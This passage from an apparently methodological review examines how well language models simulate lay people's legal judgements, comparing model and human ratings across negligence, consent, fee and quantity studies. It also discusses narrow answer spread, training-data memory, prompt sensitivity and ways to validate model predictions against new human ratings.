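| 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence (21 points) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | Negligence (21 points) | +1.11 (not significant) | +4.41 |
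| The lie is about reward points, not the product | Consent (1–7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |
| The lie is about reward points, not the product | Importance of the lie (1–7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |

The negligence study repeated Jaeger's first experiment. Six of the seven models gave common practice more weight than cost, as people had. But the models also responded clearly to cost. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that people care about it too and Jaeger's study was too small to show it. The second explanation is less convincing, because Jaeger also found no effect when the contrast in cost was much larger.

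In the consent study, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer consented more after that lie than after the lie about the product. Seven of eight models reproduced each of these two results. But after the lie about points, people rated consent 4.72 out of 7, while the models rated it 2.42. A lawyer who asked the models whether ordinary people would see consent here would probably get the wrong answer.

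The third study concerned a $2.99 fee that appeared only in the small print, after the seller had promised no fees. Lay people thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the consumer had consented to it, and found it unfair. All eight models put the three ratings in the same order, but legally trained participants did too, so the order doesn't show that models answer like lay people. When Arbel compared the average ratings, five of the eight models were closer to the lay group than to the legally trained one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

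Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. This fairly summarises the first two studies, except for the effect of cost.

### Twenty-five questions of quantity

Patel and colleagues compared the amounts that people and models gave. For 25 questions, about half of their 500 participants estimated the reasonable quantity and the rest estimated the ideal one. This let the researchers check whether the models' answers leaned towards the ideal. Twenty-six models from 2024 and 2025 answered the "reasonable" version of each question 20 times, giving 520 answers per question.

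The researchers used three tests to compare human and model answers on each of 25 questions, and corrected for the number of questions. The overall distribution of answers differed significantly between people and models on 23 questions, the spread on 20, and the tendency to give higher or lower answers on 19. Most of the differences in that tendency were moderate. On only four questions would a randomly chosen model answer be higher than a randomly chosen human answer at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time.

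Patel and colleagues conclude that models track human judgements fairly well and that no average is wildly different. Some of their own medians make this hard to accept:

| Question | Median for people | Median for models |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Days the government may detain an immigrant for removal | 10 | 90 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
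| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Months an employer may stop a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues see a lean towards government and corporations in these answers. But the models also tended to let cities charge less for a permit to demonstrate, allow technology companies fewer data breaches, and accept smaller cost overruns from builders. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't design the questions to detect such a lean. The models may instead be repeating figures from existing law. US immigration law, for example, generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order.

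The evidence on demographic groups is weaker. Patel and colleagues scored how closely the models' pattern of answers across all 25 questions resembled each group's, with a score of 1 meaning the same pattern. The score was slightly higher for people with a bachelor's degree than for those without one (0.706 against 0.687), for white participants than for others (0.702 against 0.686), for people over 44 than for younger people (0.706 against 0.691), and for men than for women (0.702 against 0.695).

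All four gaps were highly significant, but the test treated thousands of computer-generated samples from the same few hundred people as separate evidence, so generating more samples would make the p-values smaller without adding any participants. The human groups differed detectably from one another in only three comparisons.

Patel and colleagues removed outliers from both sets of answers, which probably had little effect on the medians. On the detention question, 219 of roughly 250 human answers remained. Even if all the missing answers were very long periods, restoring them would move the median up by only about 15 places in the ranking.

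Trimming could have affected the comparison of spread more. Removing extreme human answers makes people look more alike, so the real gap in spread may be larger than the published one. But the same rule also made the models look more alike. On one question only 392 of their 520 answers remained, though some of the missing ones may have been unusable rather than extreme. On six questions at least half of the model answers were identical, so the usual rule would have removed every answer that differed, and the researchers switched to a threshold of three standard deviations. They argue that their tests are robust to extreme answers. Publishing the results with and without trimming would test this.

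### The right average and the wrong spread

Suppose ten people say how many hours' notice a landlord should reasonably give, and a model answers the same question ten times:

| | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6, 12, 12, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 42, 48 | 24 | 12.3 |
| Model | 24 every time | 24 | 0 |

The model's answers have the right mean and median, but they leave out the views of the two people who think a day's notice is too short and the three who would accept 12 hours or less. If 20% of the public want more than 24 hours, a random jury of twelve has a 93% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹²), whereas the model's answers imply a chance of zero.

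The real answers to this question were similar. Most models said 24 hours, which was also the median for Americans in the ten-country study by Tobia and colleagues. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. But across 22 of the questions, measured by typical distance from the median, the models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, equally spread on four, and further apart on five. These figures combine 26 models, so a researcher who uses only one may get even less variety.

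A language model that always gives the majority's answer would make a 60–40 split among lay judges look like a consensus. This may do little harm when the law or arithmetic settles the question. But when the question is whether a landlord who misses a deadline should lose the whole deposit, the researcher also wants to know how much people disagree.

A narrow spread in a model's ratings can also lead researchers who use them to plan a study to recruit far too few people. Suppose ratings of sound and flawed answers differ by 0.5 points on average for both people and a model, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for people and 0.5 for the model. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is to recruit about 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² people per group, which gives 144 with the human standard deviation and 16 with the model's.

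### What simulation is useful for

Querying a model is cheaper and faster than surveying people. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for a single US government survey. He also notes that the Federal Trade Commission relied on a survey about 25 years old when it reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" labels. Simulating responses with a model might at least have indicated whether a new survey was worth paying for.

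*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of use "simulate-then-validate". For example, a researcher studying AI answers could write 200 matched pairs of answers, use a model to look for confusing instructions and unintended second flaws, and then test the best pairs on people. A bad suggestion from the model does limited harm because the human study comes afterwards.

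Simulations are much less reliable for deciding whether an effect exists. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had *not* been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be no evidence that people respond to the change. (Some of the human studies may have missed real effects, so the true rate of false alarms could be lower.)

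Correlations can make models look more precise than they are. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a correlation above 0.90 between models' and people's moral judgements. A model could still have a correlation that high if the differences between its judgements of the items were twice as large as people's.

### Memory, prompts and models judging models

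A model may reproduce a human result because its training data included the original study. The three studies Arbel reran all appeared years before the models he used. He points out that a model repeating legal doctrine would have answered differently from lay people, while one repeating the studies would have matched them. The models' strong response to cost suggests that they weren't simply repeating Jaeger's results. Arbel accepts that he can't completely rule out an effect from the studies being in the training data.

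Patel and colleagues think the answers to their questions are unlikely to be in the models' training data, although Tobia published average answers to thirteen of them in 2018. Comparing those thirteen with the twelve new questions gives a rough check. The largest gap between the cumulative shares of human and model answers is similar for both sets, averaging 0.36 for Tobia's questions and 0.38 for the new ones, so memory of Tobia's paper probably didn't help the models much.

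The wording of the prompt can also matter. In Jaeger's experiment, common practice affected people's judgements about 4.5 times as much as cost did. For the models, the ratio was 1.3 without personas and 2.2 with them. Personas brought the effect of cost closer to the human one but moved the effect of common practice further away, so they weren't a general improvement. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and reports the best match will overestimate how well that prompt works on new questions. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), a blog post about a law article, calls the results of experiments on legal interpretation with models "brittle and arbitrary".

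A model used to judge another model's answers may share its errors. Patel and colleagues cite research in which different models gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended questions, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deposit deadline in 20 of 100 answers, and the judging model has learned the same wrong deadline for 15 of them. If it checks only the deadline, it will approve those 15. A judging model may also react differently from people to an answer's length, tone or source label.

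### Validation with new human ratings

To check a model's predictions, a researcher should fix the model, the prompt and the settings, then write new matched answers and record the predictions before any person rates them. Answers written after the model's training ended can't have appeared in its training data. Hullman and colleagues describe another method, which works even if the model has memorised some of the items. The researcher lists every question of interest, draws a random sample for people to answer, and splits the sample in two, using one half to choose the prompt and the other to measure the model's accuracy with that prompt.

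The comparison has to cover the result the researcher cares about, because a model can have no average error and still get the sound–flawed difference badly wrong:

| Polished answers | Lay judges | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.8 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| Flawed | 4.9 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | 5.35 | 5.35 | 0 |
| Sound–flawed difference | 0.9 | 1.7 | +0.8 |

Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

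*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends calibrating the model on human data and then running an equivalence test before relying on its estimates. This procedure validates estimates of averages and differences between averages, but not predictions about individuals or the spread of opinion. A study of disagreement must therefore also compare the share of people who choose each point on the scale with the share of simulated judges who choose it.

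Even a perfect prediction won't match a small panel exactly, because human panels also differ from one another. Comparing the panel with a second group of lay judges shows how close a match to expect. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, models used long interviews to predict how 1,000 people would answer a survey. The models predicted the answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated them two weeks later.

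If the model fails the test, its ratings may still be useful alongside human ones. The correction that combines a large lay sample with a small expert sample can also combine a large set of model ratings with a small set of lay ratings. Suppose a model predicts a difference of 0.90 between sound and flawed answers across 1,000 pairs. On a random 100 of those pairs, it predicts a difference of 0.95, but the difference in lay people's ratings is 0.70. The corrected estimate is 0.90 − (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.65. The researcher still needs new human ratings for each new population or kind of answer.
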